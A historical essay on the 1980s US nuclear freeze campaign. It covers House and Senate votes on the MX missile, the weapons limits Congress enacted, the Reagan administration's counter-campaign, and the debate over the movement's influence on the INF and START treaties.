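On 20 July 1983 the House voted 220 to 207 against an amendment to strike $2.6 billion for the first 27 MX missiles. The Christian Science Monitor's *House vote shows MX support slipping* (1983) emphasised how much the margin had shrunk since May. About fourteen hours later the House cut the order to 21 missiles and $2.2 billion by removing six spares and test vehicles. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's attempt to forbid spending on deployment lost in the Senate six days later, 42 to 57.

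The July vote is the better comparison with December 1982, because both were about paying for production. Opponents of the MX won 245 votes in December but only 207 in July, although the new House had 26 more Democrats and had endorsed the freeze. The missile's new basing plan, the bipartisan commission behind it and Reagan's promise on arms control mattered more to the members in the middle than the freeze vote did.

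In November, the House voted 208 to 217 against Addabbo's amendment to strike the $2.2 billion. Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 409* (1983) gives this count but labels the motion as passed. Southern Changes lists the amendment among the failed attempts to stop the missile. In the Senate, an amendment by Dale Bumpers of Arkansas to delete the MX money lost by 37 to 56 on 7 November.

The next attempt in the House failed by 212 to 218 on 16 May 1984. The Atlanta magazine Southern Changes listed how each member from eleven Southern states had voted on both occasions. Of the 72 Democrats who supported the MX in May, 51 were Southerners. Six Southern Democrats who had opposed the missile in November now supported it. If four of them had opposed it again, the attempt would have succeeded, 216 to 214. Five other Southerners, four of them Democrats, switched from supporting the missile to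 opposing it. Elliott Levitas, whose amendment had put a deadline on the freeze, supported the missile both times.

In North Carolina, freeze campaigning was only loosely connected to these votes. Organisers had gathered more than 40,000 signatures and won the support of seven cities and the lower house of the legislature, but lost by one vote in the state senate, according to *The Freeze Down South* in Southern Changes. In May 1984, three of the state's Democrats in Congress switched to supporting the MX missile and two switched to opposing it.

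Defence contractors were also lobbying. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 1983, in an article among the Reagan Library clippings, that units of Avco had paid $4,000 in one day to William Chappell, a Florida Democrat on the subcommittee that handled the Pentagon's budget. Avco stood to profit from full production. Chappell already strongly supported the missile, so the payment looks more like a reward than the cause of his vote.

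### The missile and the talks

After the May 1984 vote the House adopted a compromise by Aspin. According to NZPA-AP's *MX hangs on Kremlin's return to talks*, the Pentagon could buy 15 of the 40 missiles Reagan wanted for the next year only if the Soviet Union, which had walked out of arms talks in late 1983, had not returned by April. If it did return, production would wait another six months while Congress reviewed the matter. Republican leaders accepted this because they feared losing all the money.

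The compromise gave the Soviet government a reason to come back, and it made an American missile conditional on Soviet conduct, much as freeze supporters wanted. But by autumn the two chambers had agreed instead on a second group of 21 missiles, with funding withheld until 1985. Each chamber would then have to vote twice to release the money, once to authorise it and once to appropriate it.

New talks opened in Geneva in March 1985, two weeks before the House voted. In 1984 Reagan had said that without the MX, the Soviet Union would have less incentive to return to negotiations. After it returned, Aspin, now chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said it would be "crazy" to take something away from American negotiators. Supporters thus used the talks to argue for the missile both when the Soviet Union stayed away and when it took part. Critics replied that the MX had never been an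 issue in Geneva and that Moscow cared more about the new missiles in Europe.

The Senate approved the MX money twice, both times by 55 to 45. The House's first vote was 219 to 213 in favour, with 61 Democrats for and 24 Republicans against (*House Votes MX Funding, 219-213*, Los Angeles Times). The administration had flown its chief negotiator, Max Kampelman, home to telephone members. Speaker O'Neill, who opposed the missile, pointed to $99 billion in federal spending whose destination the administration could influence. Another Democratic leader said some members believed that Republicans would go easier on them at the next election. These accusations came from the losing side, but O'Neill said that the day before the vote he had counted enough votes to win. A senior Pentagon official told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that Aspin's support had been critical.

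The table lists the main House votes on MX money. The last column gives the smallest number of members who could have reversed each result by switching their votes.

| Date | Question | Vote | Outcome | Switches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 December 1982 | Delete $988 million for production | 245–176 | Money refused | 35 |
| 24 May 1983 | Release development money | 239–186 | Money released | 27 |
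| 20 July 1983 | Strike authority to buy missiles | 207–220 | Missile survives | 7 |
| 1 November 1983 | Strike $2.2 billion for 21 missiles | 208–217 | Missile survives | 5 |
| 16 May 1984 | Stop further production | 212–218 | Missile survives | 4 |
| 26 March 1985 | Authorise 21 more | 219–213 | Money released | 3 |
| 28 March 1985 | Appropriate the money for them | 217–210 | Money released | 4 |
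| 13 May 1987 | Delete $674 million for 12 missiles | 163–258 | Missile survives | 48 |

Opposition to the MX missile was strongest after the freeze campaign's best year. In the autumn of 1985 the House voted 211 to 208 to delete a dozen of the missiles, then reversed itself 214 to 210 (Associated Press, *House Rejects, OKs 12 MXs*). By 1987 the opposition had collapsed, probably because Congress had already settled the main question.

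### The limits that became law

Congress settled the dispute by capping the number of missiles deployed. Several other limits on nuclear and related weapons became law between 1982 and 1992.

| Limit | Law | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| MX development | Public Law 97-377, December 1982 | No full-scale development of a basing plan until both chambers approve; they did so in May 1983 |
| Second group of MX missiles | Defence legislation for fiscal 1985 | No money until 1985, and then only after two votes in each chamber; all four succeeded |
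| Deployed MX missiles | Defence authorisation for fiscal 1986, Public Law 99-145 | No more than 50 in Minuteman silos |
| Anti-satellite tests | Defence appropriations for fiscal 1986, in Public Law 99-190 | No money to test the American weapon against an object in space unless the Soviet Union carries out such a test |
| Nuclear tests | Energy and water appropriations for fiscal 1993, Public Law 102-377 | No tests before July 1993, a small number until September 1996, then none unless another country tests |

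Congress capped the MX at 50 missiles, half the 100 that Reagan had planned. The Air Force put those 50 in Wyoming. Each missile carried 10 warheads, so the cap kept 500 warheads out of service. A freeze adopted in 1983 would have stopped all 1,000. Helms had said a freeze would block eight weapons, and by the end of 1985 Congress had capped only one of them, the MX.

The freeze campaign helped keep the MX controversial, and Charles Bennett, a Florida Democrat who usually supported weapons requests, took the narrow vote of March 1985 as a sign that "the public doesn't like the MX missile". But the terms of the cap fit the older dispute about basing better than they fit the freeze campaign. Nunn, the cap's main sponsor in the Senate, objected to putting more of the missiles in silos that the Soviet Union could destroy. Cost also mattered. By 1985 the government had spent $12.5 billion on the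 MX, and congressional auditors expected the full programme to cost $26.3 billion, not counting work to strengthen the silos. Without the freeze movement, the House might still have limited the missile, though perhaps later.

The limit on anti-satellite tests was closest in form to what the campaign wanted. In July 1983 the House had refused, by 142 votes to 275, to hold up flight tests of the weapon until Congress authorised them, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 250* (1983). That December the campaign's national conference put anti-satellite weapons on its list of programmes to suspend if the Soviet Union did the same. The 1985 law set almost the same condition. It worked partly because the Soviet Union had announced a halt to its own tests in August 1983, so Congress could hold the Pentagon to a pause the Soviet Union was already observing. But arms control specialists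 had been arguing for such a limit for their own reasons, so the similar wording does not show who persuaded the members.

Other limits, including Aspin's plan for 15 missiles, passed only the House. In August 1986 the House voted to cut off money for nearly all nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union stopped testing too, but its negotiators dropped the provision that October, just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Reykjavik. Freeze supporters also tried to write their whole programme into law. A Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Freeze and Arms Reduction Act, H.R. 6210, appears in the 1984 index of the Congressional Record but was never enacted.

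The limit on nuclear testing came into force ten years after the statewide freeze ballots. One of its three main sponsors in the Senate was Mark Hatfield, who had proposed a freeze amendment to SALT II in 1979 and sponsored the freeze resolution with Kennedy. No other enacted limit has such a direct personal link to the freeze. But the freeze campaign had merged into another organisation five years earlier, the Soviet Union no longer existed, and Russia was keeping to a pause in testing that Gorbachev had announced in 1991. President Bush opposed the limit, but it was part of a bill that also funded the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge physics project in his home state of Texas. He could not stop the limit without vetoing the whole bill, which he signed on 2 October 1992, a month before the presidential election.

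## Facing the White House: opposition, concessions and the later treaties

President Bush accepted the 1992 testing limit because it was part of a bill he wanted. Ten years earlier, the Reagan White House had tried to keep the freeze from gaining that kind of influence in Congress. David Gergen, Reagan's communications director, recalled that many officials saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Robert McFarlane, Reagan's deputy national security adviser at the time, told Wittner in a 1999 interview that he had worried about losing the votes in Congress to fund new nuclear weapons, and about the 1984 election.

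### The campaign against the ballots

According to McFarlane, officials planned "a huge effort" against the freeze after Kennedy and Hatfield announced their resolution in March 1982. He chaired a group from the CIA, the Defense and State departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the US Information Agency, which normally dealt with foreign audiences. He told the group's members and their deputies to travel the country and speak against the freeze. The administration denied at the time that it was campaigning against the state ballot measures.

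McFarlane was recalling events from 17 years earlier, but memos in Reagan's presidential library support his account. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* cites one from 28 May 1982 in which Gergen reported that a "Public Affairs Group on Nuclear Issues" had been created, with himself and McFarlane in charge. Peterson's *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?* (2011) found that a month earlier James Baker, the chief of staff, had given Gergen the public side of the work and McFarlane the policy side.

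White House staff disagreed about tone. Red Cavaney, deputy director of the office that dealt with outside groups, thought it would be "exceedingly difficult" to neutralise the movement and aimed only to lower its intensity. He advised against deriding its supporters, since their beliefs might have moral roots. William Clark, the national security adviser, wanted to take the offensive before the November elections but warned against making enemies of people like the evangelist Billy Graham, the Catholic bishops or the mayor of Pella, Iowa. John Kwapisz, a lawyer who knew field organising, wanted to describe the movement as the work of veterans of the Vietnam protests and to answer it through churches and schools.

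Baker's assistant James Cicconi argued that the administration would not win over any significant part of the movement unless it adopted the language of the freeze. Reagan's allies in Congress took the same approach in the Jackson–Warner resolution and in the substitute the House adopted that August.

Elizabeth Dole, who ran Cavaney's office, set up an operation labelled "Anti Freeze Effort" in the files for Wisconsin, the first state to vote. Her staff telephoned and wrote to the governor, pressed the other main candidates, sent senior speakers and placed articles in newspapers. Maar found that the White House worked with local opponents in every state that voted. Reagan went to California in July and said that a freeze would leave the country "desperately vulnerable to nuclear blackmail". The freeze lost only in Arizona.

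After the elections Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative activist, urged the White House to appoint someone to coordinate its work against the freeze. Dole agreed, and in a memo on 23 November she asked Baker to make sure all the relevant offices gave the same message. Clark had asked for a coordinated strategy seven months earlier, so the memo supports Peterson's judgement that the 1982 response was a muddle.

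The White House was much better prepared when ABC broadcast *The Day After* in November 1983. Reagan saw the film in advance and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". His staff listed 26 possible responses, none of which disputed its picture of nuclear war. Gergen wanted the public to ask how to prevent such a war and to conclude that Reagan's policies were the answer. George Shultz, the secretary of state, gave an interview straight after the broadcast, and a friendly lobbying group held 110 press conferences the next morning. The researchers who found that the film did not change opinions on arms control were therefore measuring the combined effect of the film and the government's reply.

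### The charge of foreign control

Reagan told a gathering of veterans in October 1982 that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest supporters of peace. On 11 November, nine days after the ballots, he told a press conference that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the movement. When reporters asked for evidence, he cited two articles in Reader's Digest and a report by the House Intelligence Committee. Edward Boland, the Massachusetts Democrat who chaired that committee, answered that FBI and CIA officials had found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed, managed or manipulated the movement. The FBI reached the same conclusion in a report that the government released in declassified form in March 1983.

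In December, Reagan still insisted that Leonid Brezhnev had been the first person to propose a freeze, in February 1981. Forsberg's Call was ten months older than that, Hatfield had offered his amendment in 1979, and President Lyndon Johnson had suggested a freeze in the 1960s.

Peterson writes that the Soviet government hoped the protests would make Western European governments back out of taking the new American missiles. The FBI's finding refuted the claim that the Soviet Union ran the American movement, but it could not settle Reagan's milder claim that sincere people were helping the Soviet Union without knowing it. That claim depended on whether a freeze would favour Moscow, which was the old argument about parity.

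The accusation seems to have damaged the movement's leaders more than their proposal. Nearly four in ten Americans believed it after the elections, but support for a freeze barely moved between 1982 and 1983. Peterson adds that because the movement was loosely organised, it had no single leader with the standing to rebut a president.

### Abortion, school prayer and the churches

The churches worried the White House more than the peace groups did, because Reagan needed churchgoers' votes. In 1980 he beat Carter among Catholics by 47 per cent to 46, and in the 1982 elections the Republicans lost seven per cent of the Catholic vote. In April 1982 Thomas Melady, a Catholic academic at the Education Department, warned Baker that Reagan's opponents were trying to set the president against the Pope on nuclear weapons. Melady wanted the administration to show that its position was the moral one.

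In August, Reagan told a Catholic audience in Hartford, Connecticut, that the freeze movement's ideas were "obsolete" and "sterile". According to The New York Times, his defence of nuclear deterrence drew mild applause. The audience responded much more warmly when he turned to abortion, school prayer and tax relief for parents who paid for private education.

In November, 276 bishops met in Washington to debate a pastoral letter that condemned the arms race. An unsigned memo that circulated in the White House the next month accused them of dragging out the debate to keep their opposition to Reagan on the front pages. The memo's one proposed remedy, in capital letters, was "THE ABORTION ISSUE". The bishops disagreed about whether abortion or nuclear weapons mattered more, so talking about abortion would divide them. Morton Blackwell, a special assistant in Dole's office, also wanted to draw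 Catholics' attention away from the freeze by promoting the views on abortion they shared with Reagan.

Peterson treats this use of social issues as the administration's blueprint for defending its foreign policy. The memos are good evidence of what some of the staff intended, but there is little evidence that the tactic changed any bishop's mind. The letter condemned both abortion and the arms race, which made it harder to set one issue against the other. Cortright (2022) notes in *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* that the 1983 version did not explicitly endorse the freeze but called for "immediate bilateral agreements" to halt testing, production and deployment, in the same words as Forsberg's Call. Officials then began saying that they agreed with the letter.

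The White House also misjudged evangelical Protestants. Cavaney assumed that nearly all of them would back the administration, and he suggested the television preacher Pat Robertson as a leader for the religious opposition to the freeze. Jerry Falwell, another television preacher, was already buying newspaper advertisements against "freezeniks". Reagan addressed the National Association of Evangelicals in Florida on 8 March 1983, the day of the House Foreign Affairs Committee's last session on its freeze resolution. He called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and said he would agree to a freeze "if only we could freeze the Soviets' global desires". A Gallup poll published four months later found that evangelicals favoured a freeze by more than three to one, much like everyone else.

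Social issues still helped Reagan in the 1984 election, because a Catholic who supported a freeze could vote for him over abortion.

### Giving doubtful members something else to support

Reagan's first replies to the freeze contradicted each other. In Oklahoma City on 16 March 1982 he said the freeze did not go far enough, because he wanted reductions. Two weeks later he said it would lock in a Soviet lead. Neither reply gave nervous members of Congress much to tell their constituents. Between mid-April and early May, the White House found better ones.

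| 1982 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 March | Members introduce the Kennedy–Hatfield resolution |
| 16 April | Cavaney warns that the movement may dominate public debate |
| 17 April | Reagan says on the radio that a nuclear war "cannot be won" |
| 18–25 April | Ground Zero Week takes place in 650 communities |
| 22 April | Clark urges colleagues to promote START heavily |
| 28 April | Baker divides the work between Gergen and McFarlane |
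| 9 May | Reagan proposes START |

In the radio address, Reagan said that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", a line he repeated for years. He also said he was with those who protested against nuclear war. In 1981 he had told reporters that he could imagine the two sides using tactical nuclear weapons on the battlefield without either superpower "pushing the button". The new line did not cancel any weapons or change any war plans, but it let members of Congress vote against a freeze without seeming to defend officials who talked about winning a nuclear war.

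START mattered more, because it gave members a negotiation to support. Knopf (2018), summarising his research in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, found that the administration had meant to put off strategic talks until it had completed a huge round of new weapons, and that pressure from the freeze movement made it start talks with the Soviet Union earlier and hurry its own proposals through the bureaucracy. Clark's memo fits this well, since he was asking for START as an answer to the protests seventeen days before Reagan announced it.

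Most observers doubted that Reagan's START proposal was serious. It called for deep cuts in land-based missiles, where the Soviet Union was strongest, and the journalist Strobe Talbott suggested renaming it "STALL." But even members who did not expect a treaty could say that the president was already negotiating for something better than a freeze and that Congress should not get in his way. The Senate committee's text of June and the House substitute of August both endorsed START. The House margin was two votes, so many things could have decided the result, but without START Reagan's supporters would have had far less to put in their text.

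The offer also exposed the administration to pressure from Congress, which could ask how the talks were going once they existed. Cortright argues that members under pressure from freeze supporters at home demanded progress and a more moderate American position. The best example is probably the MX bargain of 1983, although Aspin and the others who made it wanted a way to vote for a missile, which was not the freeze campaign's purpose.

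Reagan's third alternative was missile defence. He announced the Strategic Defense Initiative on 23 March 1983, between the House's first long debates on the freeze and its final vote. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, had written to him the previous July that such technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to freeze supporters. A Heritage Foundation writer promised readers of Conservative Digest that such a system would "undercut the freeze crusade".

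These quotations show what Reagan's allies hoped for, but his own reasons may have been different. The plan surprised even Shultz, and it suited Reagan's personal dislike of depending on nuclear weapons. Peterson calls it partly a response to the freeze, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim. The shield had an obvious political appeal because a freeze would have left every existing missile in place, while Reagan was offering to make them useless. People who objected to the arms race could now support the president's plan for ending it.

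Maar thinks the campaign may never have recovered from the announcement of the missile shield, and that public support began to wane after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner in September 1983. The polls Kennedy cited in October do not support the second claim, because they still showed more than three quarters of Americans in favour. The shield also did not stop the House from passing its resolution in May. If missile defence hurt the campaign, it probably did so by replacing the freeze as the subject politicians and journalists discussed.

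### The INF and START treaties

The treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces, or INF, grew out of the zero option Reagan offered in November 1981. The offer's main advocate was Richard Perle, a Pentagon official who opposed most arms control and, according to Peterson, wanted Moscow to refuse. The State Department preferred a plan that would have let each side keep up to 100 launchers, but Reagan found zero easier to explain. In July 1982, a few weeks after the rally in Central Park, the chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, took a walk in the woods near Geneva with his Soviet counterpart and worked out a compromise that left some missiles on both sides. The White House studied it over the summer and turned it down, so the protests had not made the administration flexible about terms.

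In March 1983 Reagan offered an interim agreement under which each side could keep 300 warheads on the way to zero. The Soviet government did not accept it, the American missiles began to arrive in Europe late that year, and Soviet negotiators walked out. Talks resumed in March 1985, the month Mikhail Gorbachev took power. At Reykjavik in October 1986 he and Reagan discussed abolishing nuclear weapons, but they parted without an agreement because Gorbachev wanted limits on missile defence and Reagan refused them. The missile defence programme, which Reagan's allies had welcomed as a reply to the freeze, was thus an obstacle to a far larger agreement. In February 1987 Gorbachev decided to negotiate on the European missiles separately, and the two leaders signed the INF Treaty that December.

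The INF Treaty abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. It also provided for on-site inspections, which critics of the freeze had doubted the Soviet Union would ever allow. The START treaty, which Bush and Gorbachev signed in July 1991, limited each side to 1,600 strategic missiles and bombers carrying no more than 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules. The Senate consented to the INF Treaty in 1988 and to START in 1992, and both later became binding.

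The INF Treaty and START were closer to what Jackson and Warner had asked for than to the immediate halt that Kennedy and Hatfield wanted. The INF Treaty removed Soviet missiles that a freeze would have left in place. START cut the totals but largely let the two countries keep modernising their weapons within the lower limits.

### The dispute over credit

Wittner, Maar and Cortright give the movement much of the credit for these agreements. Wittner makes the broadest claims, arguing that activists and Gorbachev "boxed in" Reagan and Bush. He writes that by the early 1990s the two countries had stopped testing, developing and deploying nuclear weapons. That is too strong, since the American pause in testing came only in October 1992 and the Pentagon had kept deploying new weapons after 1983.

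Wittner's best evidence of pressure comes from Shultz's memoirs. In the autumn of 1983 Reagan told him that "if things get hotter and hotter and arms control remains an issue", he might go to see Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Reagan was tying a radical step to domestic politics, and he was speaking privately to someone he had no need to impress. Shultz published the remark ten years later, but he was horrified by the idea and had no obvious reason to make the protesters look influential.

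Other writers, including Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson, instead attribute Reagan's policy to his own wish to abolish nuclear weapons, which was much older than the freeze. As an actor in 1945, he belonged to a group that wanted international control of atomic energy and an end to atomic weapons. The demonstration in Central Park seems to have made little impression on him. Peterson points out that his diary entry for that day mentions a film he disliked but not the demonstration. Schell also described Reagan as an abolitionist, but one who turned to the idea after 1983, to the surprise of the freeze campaign, according to a report of a 2010 lecture in the German Historical Institute's *The Fate of the Earth Revisited* (2010).

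An anti-nuclear conviction dating from 1945 does not explain why Reagan opposed every arms control agreement his predecessors had negotiated, or why he started to talk differently in April 1982. Maar makes this point and doubts that Reagan ran his own nuclear policy. But political pressure does not explain why Reagan discussed abolishing nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in 1986. By then he had won his last election, the freeze movement was past its peak, and he had faced no demand for abolition in polls or ballots. Knopf suggests how the two explanations might fit together, citing some evidence that the movement helped to "tease out a latent streak of anti-nuclear sentiment" in him.

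In *Dreams for a Decade*, Freeman counts Reagan and Gorbachev as nuclear abolitionists alongside the protesters, and argues that together they moved both governments from limiting their arsenals to reducing them. She describes the documents she relies on in an interview with Johnson (2024), *A Conversation with Dr. Stephanie Freeman*. Reagan's daughter Patti Davis arranged for him to meet Helen Caldicott, a paediatrician and one of the best-known anti-nuclear campaigners, at the White House in December 1982. He later mentioned Caldicott in National Security Council meetings on arms control.

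This is direct proof that a campaigner was on Reagan's mind while he was making policy. According to Freeman, Reagan thought the freeze would endanger the country and wanted to prove that a build-up would bring reductions sooner. The movement did influence him, because he was trying to reach its goal first, but that led him to build the weapons it wanted to stop.

Freeman also argues that activists changed the substance of both countries' policies, and this claim has met the most resistance. Griffith (2025), reviewing her book *Dreams for a Decade*, writes that she exaggerates their effect. Griffith argues that the administration held to the zero option, ignored the demand to stop deployment and put hundreds of missiles into Europe, which gave it something to trade for the Soviet ones. Reagan had also been calling for on-site inspection since 1978. Griffith slightly overstates how firmly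 the administration held to the zero option, given its interim offer of 1983, but elimination remained the aim and the treaty achieved it.

The movement also weakened before the treaties came. Peterson argues that it had lost its force before Reagan's re-election campaign and had no influence on policy in his second term. Peterson's documents come mostly from 1982, so they are better evidence of the White House's early alarm than of what happened later. But Wittner himself reports that press coverage fell quickly after 1983 and that the movement dwindled in the late 1980s. Cortright, who has written a memoir of the movement, objects that membership of the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy kept rising and that its allies won votes on the MX and on testing. Those votes restrained American weapons, but the INF Treaty did not depend on them.

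The American offer in the INF talks was much the same from 1981 to 1987. The protests peaked in 1982 and 1983, when the Soviet Union turned the offer down, and were much smaller in 1987, when it accepted. The biggest change by then was in the Soviet leadership. Gorbachev was therefore essential, and the movement's claim to credit for the INF Treaty depends largely on whether it influenced him.

There is some evidence that it did. In February 1987 Gorbachev attended a three-day forum in Moscow with activists and left-leaning politicians from abroad. He said afterwards that his conversations there had shaped his decision, later that month, to separate the INF talks from the disputes over strategic weapons and missile defence. Freeman considers that decision critical to the treaty. Wittner quotes Gorbachev telling The Washington Post in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of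 anti-war movements and of physicians and scientists.

Gorbachev had good reason to flatter Western activists, and after Reykjavik separate talks were an obvious thing to try. The American missiles in Europe also gave him a motive, unrelated to protest, to make a deal. The Strategic Studies Quarterly reviewer admires Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade* but describes its evidence as ranging from solid to circumstantial. The reviewer's main example is her claim that European activism explains Gorbachev's restraint in 1989. Soviet records of what he told his advisers before his February 1987 decision would be better evidence than anything he said in public afterwards.

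The evidence that the freeze movement influenced START itself is thinner still. Freeman's history ends in December 1989, a year and a half before Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty, and Peterson's ends with the election of 1984. The movement can be credited with a part in the start of the talks in 1982, which is also where the most systematic research places its influence. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) statistically analyzed American willingness to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War and found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant factor. Presidents made few such decisions, so the statistical result needs the support of his case studies.

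One of those cases concerned the protests of the 1950s against nuclear testing. President Eisenhower had his own ideas for arms control and no special interest in a test ban, but protest at home and abroad persuaded his administration to put testing first. Those protesters got their particular subject onto the agenda, whereas the freeze movement, by Knopf's account, got arms control in general onto it but never its own proposal. He found that protest had little effect on the details in either period once serious negotiations began. Knopf had himself protested against the arms race as a student and worked against the MX as an intern in Washington, so any bias he had would have led him to claim more for protest.

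Knopf adds that citizens' groups can help a president win the Senate's consent to a treaty. Reagan needed little help because his record as an opponent of arms control protected him from the suspicion Carter had faced. The Senate approved the INF Treaty 93 to 5 in May 1988.

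## Judging the result: why so little became law

In 1987 the freeze campaign merged with the Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), which had campaigned against nuclear tests since 1957. By the time the Senate approved the INF Treaty the next year, Congress had capped one American missile and restricted tests of one anti-satellite weapon, though seven in ten Americans had supported a full freeze. Congress did not limit nuclear tests until 1992. Writers on the movement have offered several explanations for the gap between public support and legislation, and some account for much more of it than others.

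### A president who could refuse

One explanation is that the campaign wanted both countries to stop, so it needed Soviet consent and an American president willing to negotiate, and Reagan was not willing.

The United States and the Soviet Union signed their main binding nuclear agreements in 1963, 1972, 1987 and 1991, when both leaders wanted one. They signed none between 1982 and 1984, when the freeze movement was at its height.

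The evidence about Soviet consent is weaker than the evidence about Reagan. Moscow proposed a freeze at the United Nations in 1983, but nobody found out whether it would have let inspectors into Soviet warhead plants.

This explanation is also incomplete, because pressure did move Reagan on other matters. He brought START forward and stopped talking of winning a nuclear war, yet he never gave way on the freeze. Congress could also have halted some American programmes by limiting their funding for as long as the Soviet Union held back too, as Congress did with anti-satellite tests in 1985. Whether Reagan and Congress had to do more depended partly on how much refusing would hurt them at elections.

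### Voters who wanted a freeze and elected its opponents

Opposing the freeze seems to have done politicians little harm with voters. The clearest evidence comes from elections in which people voted on both the freeze and a candidate. According to Maar, Reagan carried 33 of the western Massachusetts communities that voted on the freeze in November 1980, and the freeze won in 30 of them. Two years later, Californians approved the freeze on the same day that they elected Pete Wilson, the mayor of San Diego, to the Senate. Wilson opposed the freeze, and he defeated Governor Jerry Brown, who supported it. Wilson was in the Senate when it set the freeze aside the following October.

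Feigenbaum, Karoly and Levy (1988), in *When votes are words not deeds*, used the California result to test a theory about advisory ballots. Voters give up nothing by casting an advisory vote, so they may use it to express a moral view and ignore their own interests. The economists reasoned that self-interested capital owners would favour nuclear weapons. They found no such pattern for capital ownership or for income, and concluded that people vote on moral grounds when doing so requires no sacrifice. The test depends on their assumption about what wealthy people gain from nuclear weapons. A rich Californian who thought the arms race might kill him would also have served his own interest by voting for the freeze. Still, the result fits the wider evidence that supporting the freeze required no sacrifice from most people.

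The campaign tried to use its support to influence the 1984 election. At a conference in St. Louis in 1983 it created Freeze Voter '84, a political action committee, which is a body that raises money for use in elections. The Peace Calendar, a disarmament newsletter, reported that Forsberg was the committee's president and that it expected to raise $1.5 million. Instead of giving candidates money, it would lend them trained volunteers, pollsters, speechwriters and lawyers. It had 20,000 volunteers in 32 states, according to Common Dreams' *The Nuclear Freeze Campaign Prevented an Apocalypse, So Can the Climate Movement* (2015).

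All the major Democratic candidates for president endorsed the freeze, which made it hard for the freeze campaign to reward one and punish another. Many activists preferred Jesse Jackson, while the more pragmatic ones backed Walter Mondale, who won the nomination. The party put the freeze in its platform. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Highlights of the Democratic draft platform*, the draft also proposed the narrower step of temporary, mutual and verifiable pauses in underground nuclear tests and tests of space weapons.

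In his campaign brochure (reproduced in Democracy in Action's *1984 Democratic Presidential Primary*), Mondale promised to "sit down with the Russians" and work out a freeze, send SALT II back to the Senate, and strengthen the regular military forces. Accounts differ on how hard he pressed the issue. The Texas Observer (1986) recalled that he "flogged away" at arms control until Reagan announced a meeting with the Soviets. A history on culture-of-peace.info, written from the movement's side, complains that he sounded more militaristic than Reagan in their televised foreign policy debate. Both accounts could be true if Mondale wanted the votes of freeze supporters but was afraid of looking weak.

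Reagan made the contrast between the candidates harder to draw. In January 1984 he told a story about a Soviet couple, Ivan and Anya, who share a room with an American couple and find they have much in common. He also spoke of compromise with Moscow, and that September he told the United Nations that the superpowers should approach each other. Cortright thinks Reagan won partly by taking over the freeze's message. Voters worried about nuclear war could now believe that either candidate would negotiate.

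Reagan carried 49 states in 1984. Maar's book on the movement describes the damage to the freeze campaign as irreparable, which Cortright considers overstated. The result was a poor measure of opinion on the freeze, since the economy was growing and Reagan was popular. According to EBSCO's *1984 Elections in the United States*, Republicans lost two seats in the Senate, although Democrats lost sixteen in the House. But the election gave no senator a reason to fear voters who supported the freeze.

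The objection to this explanation is that Congress acts on foreign policy issues even though few of them decide elections. At the start of Reagan's presidency, the public strongly wanted more defence spending (Bartels 1991, *Constituency Opinion*), and Congress passed the first of a series of budgets that raised it by 40 per cent in real terms over five years. But the president had asked for what the public wanted, so Congress only had to agree. Supporters of the freeze had to move Congress against a president, which would have taken much more determined voters.

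### A text that everyone could support

Maar blames the politicians who took up the cause. The movement grew quickly, moved from local campaigns to Washington and attracted members of Congress who supported the idea without sharing the movement's commitment. They used the movement's popularity to win elections and diluted the resolution. The best evidence is that at least 82 House members voted for both the freeze and the MX missile in the same month.

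In Cortright's account, Forsberg had not meant the Call as a bill, and Kennedy, Hatfield and Markey introduced their resolutions well before the campaign had planned to seek legislation. The campaign "had little choice but to go along", Cortright writes, and it grew more sceptical as the amendments piled up. It would have struggled to explain to volunteers why it opposed a freeze resolution from Kennedy, the best-known Democrat in the Senate.

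A stricter text might not have done better. The campaign's supporters later had one in the Arms Race Moratorium Act, which would have written into law the conditional funding cut-off that the campaign had called for in December 1983. *Nuclear Weapons Freeze*, a resolution by AFSCME, the union of state, county and municipal employees, endorsed the bill in 1984. The campaign's 1985 conference adopted a similar strategy, called the "quick freeze". Congress never enacted the whole package.

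The loose text helps explain why the victory of May 1983 meant so little, but it is a weaker explanation for why Congress passed no binding freeze. Someone who blames the text could argue that the stricter version arrived too late, after the crowds had gone home. But in August 1982, two months after the Central Park rally, the House rejected by two votes a resolution that only listed aims. A bill to stop the MX and the Trident II missile would have lost some of the members who voted for that resolution.

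### Easy to enter and hard to move

Other writers put less weight on what the campaigners did. In *Institutionalizing Dissent* (Meyer 1993), the sociologist David Meyer argues that American government still contains dissent by dividing power, much as James Madison intended. Protesters can easily gain access to some part of government, but no single part can make the decision alone. Meyer argues that these conditions, which social scientists call a movement's "political opportunity", tend to break up movements in the United States.

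He divides the process into marginalisation, depoliticisation and institutionalisation. *Social Movements and the Institutionalization of Dissent in America* (Meyer and Laschever, 2014) describes two of the effects in more detail. Officials bring in activists who accept gradual change, who then become lobbyists and campaign workers. Activists who will not compromise lose their moderate allies and move to the margins of politics.

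The freeze campaign had examples of each. Freeze Voter '84 adopted the habits of ordinary electoral politics. Activists who wanted a wider challenge to militarism lost the argument at the 1981 conference. Ground Zero Week reached millions of people without pressing for a particular policy.

Meyer and Laschever also compare federalism to a "shell game", because it can draw activists towards governments that cannot give them what they want. More than 370 city councils endorsed the freeze, but none had authority over nuclear weapons. In December 1982 the United Nations also passed two resolutions calling for a verifiable halt, by what Common Dreams' *Framing Matters* (2012) calls overwhelming margins, but they did not bind either superpower.

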